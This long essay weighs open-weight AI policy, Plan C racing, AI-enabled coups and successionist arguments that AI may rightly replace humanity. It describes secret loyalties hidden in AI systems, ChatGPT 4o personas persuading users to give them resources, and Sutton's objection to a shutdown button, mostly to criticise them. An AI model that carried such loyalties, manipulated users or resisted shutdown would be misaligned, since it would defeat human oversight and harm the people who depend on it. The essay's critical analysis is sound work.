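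In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This partly supports Buterin's argument, because effective defences exist. But organisations had years to adopt them and many did not, so inventing more defences will not be enough.

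So far attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI discovers. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that AI was helping researchers more than attackers. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. That is good news, although victims don't always notice an attack, and attackers have had little time to exploit flaws catalogued in October.

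The delay between finding and fixing a flaw also matters more when everyone has similar tools. The ledger had two duplicates in September and 1,670 by November, and VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. That person could be a criminal. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would cut the time before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the risk of rediscovery as the reason for the change, which takes effect in 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if an overworked volunteer misses it, the flaw will become public before there is a patch.

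### Tools that serve both sides

A program that finds flaws in a system is as useful to an attacker as it is to the system's owner. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker with the same tool finds five of them at random. If the owner has repaired 90, the chance that at least one of those five is still open is 42%. If she has repaired 99, the chance is 5%. The first 90 repairs lower the risk by 58 percentage points and the next nine lower it by another 37, so a defender who stops early misses much of the benefit.

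Formal verification favors defenders more strongly. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in a certain way, and a computer checks the proof. Testing, by contrast, looks for failures by running the program on many inputs. In 2025 Buterin named formal verification among the technologies that could make much better security possible. It used to be very slow, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to patch bugs first.

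These proofs cover only what they state. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other risks, such as an employee giving away a password. But within those limits, an attacker cannot find an input that causes such a crash, however good his AI is, and stealing the proof would only show him which attacks won't work.

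Nielsen doubts that people can label most technologies offensive or defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and a state could kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear. A more practical approach is to ask who would gain if both sides had the technology. Air filters and formal proofs help defenders even when attackers have them too. A program that finds software flaws helps defenders if they can fix the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, but in late 2026 many defenders could not.

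Nielsen's deeper worry is about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that would be easy to make and could destroy civilisation. Nobody knows whether any exist. If one did, and no defence could stop it, the only protection would be for nobody to discover it. Buterin's programme offers no solution to this, and general scientific acceleration could bring the discovery forward.

In less extreme cases, defenders can get a tool before attackers do. Glasswing was an attempt at this, but it required Anthropic to choose who could use its model, which is the kind of central control Buterin distrusts. If Anthropic had instead released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals could have begun searching software for flaws on the same day as the volunteers who maintain it.

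## Open-weight AI and the fear of concentrated power

Advocates of open-weight models don't want Anthropic, or anyone else, deciding who may use a model like Mythos. Many of them think it is more dangerous for a few companies or governments to control advanced AI than for everyone to have it, criminals included. Their argument has four premises:

1. If developers keep their models closed, a few companies or states will gain a lasting advantage.
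2. Publishing the weights spreads capability.
3. When many people have capable AI, they can check one another, so nobody can dominate the rest.
4. The extra misuse does less harm than the concentration of power would have done.

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. He told them that if their campaign succeeded, it would cause a different catastrophe, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of AI models risked "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". By his argument, the risk grows as AI improves, because licences for more capable models give their few holders more power.

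Buterin, quoted by CoinGape, calls open models on consumer hardware "an important hedge" against a future in which a few central servers control human thought. Even Scott Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that they could determine whether people become "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A solicitor who relies on a closed model has to accept any change its owner makes to the price or rules, but if she downloads an open one, she can keep using it after its developer goes bankrupt.

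But she can't be sure of getting the next version, as Meta's history shows. In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis calls the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open AI would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and by the time the company released its Muse Spark model without the weights in April 2026, LeCun had left.

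Meta still signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. They included Google and OpenAI, although Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that both still depend on selling access to closed models. Signing required little of them, since the letter doesn't commit any company to publishing an open model.

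### Tyranny or a mass-casualty attack

A government deciding whether to allow open weights might compare two disasters. In one, a small group uses AI to set up a tyranny that nobody can remove. In the other, an attack, perhaps with an engineered virus, kills 10 million people. Suppose that allowing open weights lowers the chance of tyranny from 4% with closed models to 2%, but raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 6%. Suppose also that each year of tyranny is as bad as a million deaths. These probabilities and the equivalence between tyranny and deaths are invented.

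Open weights then reduce the expected harm from tyranny by 2% of a million deaths for every year it would last, or 20,000 a year. They increase the expected harm from attacks by 5% of 10 million, or 500,000. Openness is therefore the better choice only if the tyranny would last more than 25 years. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Fall in chance of tyranny | Rise in chance of attack | Deaths in attack | Openness is better if tyranny would last over |
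|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 points | 10 million | 25 years |
| 0.5 points | 5 points | 10 million | 100 years |
| 2 points | 1 point | 10 million | 5 years |
| 2 points | 5 points | 1 billion | 2,500 years |

Few dictatorships have lasted a century, partly because dictators die and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI police force might never refuse, so someone who expects very capable AI has good reason to fear a tyranny that lasts for centuries. But misuse of open models could also do permanent harm if it led to an attack that killed everyone. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary tool should expect tyrannies to last about as long as they do now, which weakens the case for openness unless the added misuse is also small.

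Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them private this year can still publish them next year. That favours waiting when the danger is unclear. Open-weight advocates can reply that waiting may be irreversible too, because a company that becomes dominant in the meantime will have little reason to publish.

The two disasters are also connected. After an attack, a frightened public may accept surveillance and emergency powers, so a policy meant to prevent tyranny could help cause it. The table doesn't include this effect, which could considerably reduce the numbers in the first column.

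### How much misuse open weights would add

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Firefox's developers had published the repairs, but users had not yet received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Closed models can do similar things, but their owners can watch for such requests and close the customer's account.

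The signatories of the July letter admit that open weights carry risks, but they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seem at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic would gain from weaker open competitors, and Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, would gain from thousands of organisations buying chips to run their own models.

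Alexander is less worried about misuse than Amodei because he expects the threat to grow gradually, with AI making bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective. He thinks a government that saw even two deaths from an AI-assisted attack would panic and ban everything. In Astral Codex Ten, he concedes that attacks may be too rare to provide this warning. If AI's contribution to an attack doubled every four months, it would grow from twofold to a thousandfold in about three years. With one attempt every two years on average, there would be a 22% chance of none in that period, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophic attack.

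If a ban came only after an attack, copies of the model that helped the attacker would also remain on other people's computers. Alexander must therefore also assume that a model good enough to alarm the government is not already good enough to kill millions.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a middle course with Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing the model's weights in November 2026 but removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to somebody else's system, and a company can't remove that skill from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

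Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. That takes computing power and skill, which would stop some criminals but probably not an intelligence agency. Moonshot's approach is still worthwhile because it makes misuse harder and has little effect on honest users, but a score of 81% is a poor reason to skip the tests Amodei wants.

### Three months behind

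*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, finds an average lag of four months since January.

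Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. None of these comparisons can include closed models that their owners have never let outsiders test.

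A short gap between open and closed models supports the third premise but weakens the fourth. If open models are only three months behind, the company with the best closed model will find it harder to dominate everyone else. But defenders will also have only three months to prepare for the closed models' newest capabilities. In early December, after advances in cryptography, the US government and eight companies urged everyone to switch quickly to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that such surprises could be terrifying if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

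The advantage of a three-month lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his fear of a small lead quickly becoming a large one assumes faster-than-exponential growth. If capability doubles every six months, a company three months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI takes over AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable. At one doubling a week, it would be about 8,000 times as capable.

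Alexander expected something like this in *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025). According to its AI-written abstract, open models would fall too far behind to check the leaders. The third premise is therefore most plausible if AI improves at a steady pace. Howard's version of the argument is strongest when AI is extremely powerful, but that is also when the checks it relies on are most likely to fail.

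### Weights without chips

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Korean news site Wikitree (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 44 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. Most people who use a model of this size will therefore rent computers from someone else, who can raise the price or turn them away. But they can choose whom to rent from. Wikitree puts the cost of Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2.11 per task on one set of tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much.

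Power also depends on how many copies of a model someone can run. Publishing the weights narrows the difference in model quality but not in the number of copies. A newspaper investigating an AI company might afford 20 copies of an open model while the company runs a million copies of a slightly better one. The open model helps the newspaper a lot, but the newspaper still can't search as many documents or test as many ideas as the company.

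Training a new frontier model takes far more computing power than running an old one. Alexander says he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open partly because he assumed that anyone with the weights could become a frontier laboratory. He is less worried about safety now because people can use an open model but can't improve on it. That limit should worry advocates of openness, because if only a few organisations can train frontier models, everyone else stays independent only as long as one of them keeps publishing its models.

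Some of those organisations also rely on the closed companies whose power they are supposed to check, because they train their models on the outputs of those companies' models. This is called distillation, and it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them. If he is right, a company could stop competitors from distilling its best model by keeping it for its own staff, and the gap would grow just as the company's power became most worrying.

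Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a matter of economics than ability, since someone has to pay for each new one. The letter's signatories recognise part of this and ask policymakers to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. Wider access would support the second premise more than another set of weights that few people can afford to run at scale.

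Open weights still offer some protection against concentrated power. They limit what closed companies can charge, and they let a hospital or a small country keep a service that a foreign supplier might otherwise switch off. But a group with a large lead in superintelligence would be much harder to guard against.

### Plan C

Alexander's own proposal for such a situation would deliberately leave the lead with a few companies. In *Against SURA* (2026), he criticised people who think that any company, employee or country that takes the danger of AI seriously must stop building it at once, whether or not others do. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the full definition. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a pause that all the main countries and companies agree to. He wants to keep Plan C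 available in case Plan A fails.

Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They spend the pause making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

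Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that precautions such as delaying a risky system are costly, and that a company can afford them only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power. He thinks that if the careful companies paused today, more reckless ones would overtake them.

But the lead may be short. If the nearest competitor were Moonshot and Raschka's figure held, the third step would last about three months. Unreleased models might extend that, and each strong open-weight release would shorten it. People who want open weights to limit the leading companies are therefore shortening the lead that Plan C depends on, and many of them would welcome that effect.

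Buterin has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and his reply uses a distinction Alexander once drew between weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and weapons that work equally well for everyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C is the second kind, because any company can decide that it is the careful one and race ahead, even if it is wrong about itself. In his view, Plan C differs in tone from a cruder American nationalist wish to dominate AI but amounts to the same thing in practice. He blames a shift in the Bay Area from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones. He has more sympathy for open-weight laboratories, in China and elsewhere, than for those who call them "distillation attackers".

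Alexander answered that he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first, but that if bargaining fails, the better side has no duty to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

These are good arguments against surrender, but they leave out what victory would mean. If Ukraine wins the war, its neighbours will still have armies, whereas if Plan C works, one company or a small group of them will have an AI that nobody else can match, and everyone will depend on their having chosen its goals well. Pace's own comparison is closer to Plan C. A group of citizens hears that drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, so it raises a militia to overthrow the government first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. The citizens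 may be sincere, but a sensible government would arrest them as well as the cartels.

Buterin's reply is less convincing about what should happen if no careful company leads and no pause is possible. A less careful company could then build the same AI with fewer precautions. Buterin accepts that the danger could be close, and he has only medium confidence in his argument. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests an option between racing and surrender, in which a company stops its own training runs, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no other company joins it. This wouldn't spread power, but it would test whether other companies are willing to stop before anyone risks a final race.

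According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin suggests physically splitting the winning model's weights among several countries, so that no single organisation holds them all. This would prevent a terrorist from downloading the model and a company from running it alone. The participating countries would have to agree on what to use it for, and any of them could presumably block its use by refusing to cooperate.

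### Coups with AI

Many people who worry about misalignment share LeCun's concern about who controls AI. In *Introducing plan A*, Alexander describes the likely result of an uncontrolled leap in AI as "oligarchy or extinction". In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai doubts that the world can manage the transition without a long pause, partly because AGI may favour concentrated power in a way that has no good solution.

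Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most direct route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and enough of either can stop it by staying at home. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
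- The head of an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later follow his orders.
- A few insiders could keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves until they were strong enough to take over.

Solving the technical side of alignment would not prevent any of these. A robot that shoots protesters on its owner's orders is aligned with its owner, and better alignment would make it more likely to obey. Someone could therefore trust Plan C's companies to control their AI and still have good reason to fear how the companies would use it.

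Open weights help most against the third route, since it depends on exclusive access. They help less against the first, because a general who controls the army's robots doesn't need a better model than the public has. Their effect on secret loyalties is mixed. A defence ministry that downloads a model can test it without the supplier's permission, but a hidden loyalty might respond only to a phrase that the testers never try, and a popular open model could spread that loyalty to many countries at once.

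Davidson and his colleagues propose sharing the most advanced systems with several parties, auditing them for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If a legislature, a court and two rival companies could all use the best model, no president or chief executive would have exclusive access to it. Terrorists wouldn't have access either, because preventing a coup doesn't require giving the model to everyone. But the plan depends on whoever has the best model agreeing to share it or being forced to, and once their lead is large enough, nobody may be able to force them.

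## The view that AI may rightly replace humanity

Successionists would accept or even welcome AI in humanity's place, so they do not assume that humans should control the most capable systems. People who fear AI-enabled coups do assume this, though they disagree about who should have that control. Some successionists picture people living on comfortably under wiser machines, and others picture a world with no people left.

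In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish, Faggella called him brave, because most attendees disagreed. The writer David A. Price calls people who think AI may rightly replace humanity "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

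They have different reasons for accepting replacement. Faggella welcomes it, provided the AI is good enough. A researcher from a major AI company, who sat beside Vox's reporter at drinks afterwards, was closer to indifferent. He thought it would be fine if nobody survived, because AIs trained on human writing would carry on something of the human spirit. Others accept replacement only because they think nobody can prevent it, much as they accept their own deaths.

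These attitudes would lead people to respond differently to a treaty that could reliably keep humans in charge for the next thousand years. Someone who welcomes replacement would oppose the treaty, and an indifferent person might not vote. Someone who had only thought replacement unavoidable would learn that it could be avoided, and might well campaign for the treaty.

### Mind children

The best-known image for this view, of machines as humanity's children, comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec observed that people pass on both genes and culture, and that culture changes much faster but has so far needed people to sustain it. He argued that once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture will no longer depend on human bodies, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He expected humanity to be "usurped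 by its own artificial progeny", but said this would not be oblivion.

One of Moravec's reasons was that so much of a person's mental life dies with the body, which he thought a great loss. A cellist, for example, can pass half her genes to her daughter but none of her forty years of practice. In his later book *Robot*, according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, many of our descendants upload themselves into computers and become "ex humans".

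Moravec told *Wired* in 1995 that robots would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. The comparison holds for individual adults, who die either way. But children continue the human species, and after the robots take over there may be no more people. Moravec would reply that minds and culture would continue, but that would comfort only someone who cares more about those than about human beings.

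In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", which means favouring one's own species without good reason, by analogy with racism. Vox reports that Page wanted to let digital minds take over and Musk disagreed. According to *马斯克回顾创办OpenAI初心，因担忧AI安全被佩奇怒斥* (历史的进城, 2026), a Chinese post introducing a video of Musk, he tells the story himself, setting it at a birthday party and using it to explain why he helped to found OpenAI. This is one side's account of a private quarrel, but the accusation still deserves an answer, because anyone who favours humans ought to be able to explain how that differs from favouring their own race.

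### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, he asked whether some AIs might one day be more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars but thought it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves, Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the universe's inevitable next big step and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride.

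He set out the reasoning in September 2025 in a podcast interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

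Sutton's conclusion that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity is too strong. If each of his four premises had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. The lack of a world government makes AI hard to stop, but countries phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without one.

The premise about power is also open to doubt, since highly intelligent people such as physicists seldom govern their countries. Sutton could answer that people differ little in intelligence, and that a superintelligence might be as far above a physicist as a physicist is above a cat. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who appeared with him in Toronto, said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans have driven many species to extinction, often by taking their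 land, which is the sort of thing Sutton's premise would predict.

Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that succession is coming. Its premises don't address whether succession would be good, and Sutton himself told Patel that it could turn out well or badly. The conclusion would be true both in a future where people with better memories and artificial advisers run everything and in one where machines have killed everybody.

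Sutton therefore adds separate reasons for optimism. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph of that effort. From what he calls the point of view of the universe, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, but designers who understood an artificial mind could change it deliberately.

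Replacement by AI would certainly be remarkable, but a later stage of the universe need not be a better one. The Sun's next major stage, as a red giant, will make the Earth uninhabitable. Sutton also said he was open to change because humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed.

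### What parents owe

Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He had earlier compared AIs to children when speaking to Price, whose essay is quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton said parents would not want a button that turned their child off for doing something wrong. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

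Parents manage without such a button because a toddler is much weaker than they are, and they have years to teach her before she can do serious damage. If she grows up violent anyway, the police can arrest her. An artificial child might be cleverer than its parents from the start and able to run as a million copies, and the police might be unable to arrest it.

Calling an AI a child also doesn't make it kind. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that if we knew the next generation would be Nazis, we would have a reason not to hand them power. In his view, good parents teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, even though they don't plan their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel doubted it, but said that people give their children a good education anyway.

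By the end of the exchange, Sutton had accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added that any change should be voluntary. His comparison is therefore a better argument for alignment research than against it. If parents could choose a child's character before birth and knew the child would become more powerful than any government, they would be extraordinarily careless not to check how the child had turned out.

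Another difficulty is that successionists who describe AIs as humanity's children seem to forget that humanity also has human children, who would expect to inherit. Consider a farmer who has a daughter and has also built an AI that she has grown fond of. She could reasonably leave the AI some money, but leaving it the whole farm would disinherit her daughter. If the AI took the farm while the farmer was still alive, nobody would call that an inheritance.

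In *why i am not a successionist*, Panickssery imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She sees human evolution from earlier apes as different, because humans are those apes' descendants. Sutton would presumably count the llamas as heirs if the chimps had designed them, but the chimps would seem to have little reason to agree.

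### A worthy successor

Faggella avoids some of this trouble because he would not accept just any AI as humanity's successor. He defines a successor as worthy if its power and wisdom are so great that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops from then on. In New York he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked what people should do if AI could carry the flame further. An earlier symposium he held drew about 100 guests, according to *Wired*.

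His standard could rule out much current AI development. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose interview Faggella titled *Martin Rees - If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, sets a similar condition. Someone who agreed with both men might oppose every AI company racing ahead without knowing whether its systems were conscious or wise.

The phrase "gladly prefer" is the weak point, because an AI could meet that test by being wise or by being very persuasive. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, writes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, had already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be better at it. A safer test would count only preferences that people formed after long reflection and without the AI's help. Faggella could accept that change, though it would mean waiting for people to reflect.

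### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The most careful case for replacement begins with impartiality. If a life is valuable because of what someone experiences or achieves, it should not matter what the mind is made of. Suppose a surgeon replaced a widower's damaged neurons, one at a time, with chips that did exactly the same job. If the widower went on grieving and joking as before, his grief would not seem to count for less because part of it ran on silicon.

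That makes artificial minds our possible equals, which is a reason to treat them well but not to make way for them. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) makes the further case for replacement. It assumes that engineers will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant respect, including love, creativity and consciousness, and that they could fairly easily leave out human failings such as cruelty, hopeless desires and the decay of old age.

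He then asks what people owe to future generations. Most people would agree that it is wrong to get richer now by badly damaging the climate. But climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. People born into the hotter world would not have existed without the policy that heated it, so if their lives were worth living, it would not have made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, the reason must be that a worse-off population will exist in place of a better-off one.

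Shiller thinks the same reasoning applies to improvements. If we can greatly raise the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who those generations are. Land and energy are limited, and artificial beings could use them more efficiently. If the same resources would support either 1 billion humans with a well-being of 6 each or 5 billion artificial beings with 9 each, the artificial population would have a higher average and a higher total, so Shiller concludes that we should arrange our own extinction.

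He does not want anyone killed or coerced. People might instead have fewer children. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8 billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not say that refusing would be morally wrong.

Shiller answers several objections. If hardship gives life depth, he says, designers could include exactly as much as was good for their creations, whereas evolution is unlikely to have produced the right amount. He expects creating new beings to be easier than improving humans through medicine, and says even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. He also thinks artificial minds could be more varied than human ones, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve anything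 special humans add to the world's diversity.

His principle applies only when living people would sacrifice comparatively little, and it is doubtful that they would. He expects the last humans to be comfortable, with one another and their artificial progeny for company. But many people want children and grandchildren more than comfort, and giving them up would be one of the largest sacrifices anyone could ask them to make.

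The argument also depends on humans and AIs competing for the same resources. Shiller considers the case of a single planet, where they would compete. But many people who look forward to artificial successors, including the founders of e/acc, expect them to spread through space. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. AIs that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people, so humanity would have less reason to step aside as AIs became more capable.

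Shiller admits that a sceptic could treat his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the same choice in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical essay on three books. Some ethical principles seem to require giving human interests a radically lower priority. A reader can accept that result, or can reject the principles as false because the result is absurd. Both responses are logically consistent, and the choice depends on whether the reader is more confident in the principles or in the worth of human survival.

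### Objections and replies

The most serious factual objection is that the successors might feel nothing. On Faggella's own view, a planet of machines that wrote love poems but experienced nothing would be worthless. Shiller replies that if artificial neurons functioned like real ones and produced the same behaviour, people would have the kind of evidence they already use to decide that animals have feelings. He concedes that it is reasonable to doubt whether anyone could know if the machines had feelings.

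Chatbots' statements about themselves won't remove that doubt. Chatbots learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they could describe joy whether or not they felt it. Kulveit notes that companies often instruct them to deny being conscious, which makes their denials weak evidence too.

A successionist could still argue that replacement is worth the risk. If conscious AIs would make the future ten times as good, and unconscious ones would make it worthless, replacement has the higher expected value whenever the chance of consciousness is above 10%. Few people would risk their families' lives at those odds. The gamble is also unnecessary, because people can create and study artificial minds without replacing humanity.

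Another objection is that human relationships and projects matter in themselves, regardless of total well-being. A father who refused to exchange his daughter for a kinder and cleverer girl would not be making a mistake. Panickssery would rather see our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if it took longer and produced less total well-being. Vox's article similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

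Shiller replies that attachment to one's own kind has also led people to favour their own sex and race. This is true, and it is why partiality needs limits. It is fine for a father to love his daughter best, but that doesn't entitle him to steal another child's medicine for her. Declining to create a rival population, by contrast, takes nothing from anyone. Once conscious AIs exist, however, they will have interests too, and destroying or enslaving them for human projects would be much harder to defend.

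Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make our lives more meaningful, partly because people care that lives like theirs will continue after they die. A cancer researcher, for example, might be glad that an AI would finish her work. But she could take the same comfort if humans survived too, so the argument supports creating artificial minds but not replacing humans with them.

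Another objection concerns consent. Kulveit writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that replacement would mainly have to come by force or trickery. Moravec argued in *Wired* that people would choose it through what they buy. They would buy a robot to clean the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one clever enough to explain why they shouldn't do what they want. But someone who buys a robot to clean the house has not agreed to let it run the world. Many purchases can together produce a result that no buyer wanted, as when shoppers put every small shop in a town out of business.

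Sutton's blunter reply is that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs. This is a fair complaint about the present, but it is a poor reason to give people even less say over something larger.

Truly voluntary replacement would also be very unlikely to be complete. If 99% of people chose to have no children, the other 1% would still number 80 million. With three children per couple, their descendants would pass 8 billion again within 12 generations. So anyone who expects humanity to disappear entirely must expect somebody to stop these families from having children or make it impossible for them to live.

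Kulveit's remaining objection is that replacement may be irreversible. Philosophers do not understand consciousness or value well enough to be sure what would be lost, and he thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together. If a much wiser humanity chose to hand over to AI after long thought, that would be very different from drifting into it now. Waiting also seems to sacrifice little, since a century is one ten-millionth of the lifespan of a civilisation that could last a billion years.

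The successionist can answer that waiting is also risky. If humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself and everything it might have created, the risk over a century would be about 10%. A 2026 essay from Forethought also argues that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions quickly during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It recommends handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral philosophy, on the grounds that they would make fewer terrible moral errors. This would replace humans as decision-makers but would not necessarily end their lives.

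On those figures, waiting is still better if an AI built today would have more than a 10% chance of turning out badly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk. But people could work to reduce both during a century of waiting, and if they handed over too early, they might never get a second attempt.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit sets most of these arguments aside and asks why successionism is attractive. He argues that it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they think of themselves as good. They are also used to thinking of progress as beneficial, and it makes them sad to imagine machines outdoing everything they are proud of. Successionism relieves all of this by presenting a possible catastrophe as a noble achievement and AI's builders as its heroes.

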